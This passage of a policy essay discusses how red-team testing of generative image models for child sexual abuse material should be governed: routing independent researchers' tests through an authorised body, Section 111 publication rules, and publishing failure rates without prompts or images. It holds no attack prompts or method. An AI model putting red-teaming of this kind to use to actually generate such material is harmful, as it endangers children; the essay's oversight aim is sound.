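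It is acceptable to exclude some researchers from tests that generate images, because hundreds of separate groups should not be producing CSAM to test models. Independent researchers could instead submit a model and a test plan to an authorised body, which would run the test and return only the results. This would let critics choose what to test without handling the material themselves. Thiel worked with the Canadian centre in this way. The authorised body would need funding for these requests and a duty to explain its refusals.

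The results also have to reach the public. Section 111 does not require authorised testers to publish, and ministers could make secrecy a condition. Testers should be free to publish the model's name and failure rate once the developer has had a short time to respond, but they should never publish the prompts or images. *Tech Coalition's How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, from an industry group, cautions that a higher count of harmful outputs may only mean that a company tested more. Publishing the count alone would therefore penalise the companies that look hardest. Testers could largely meet that concern by publishing the failure rate with the number of prompts and a description of how they chose them.
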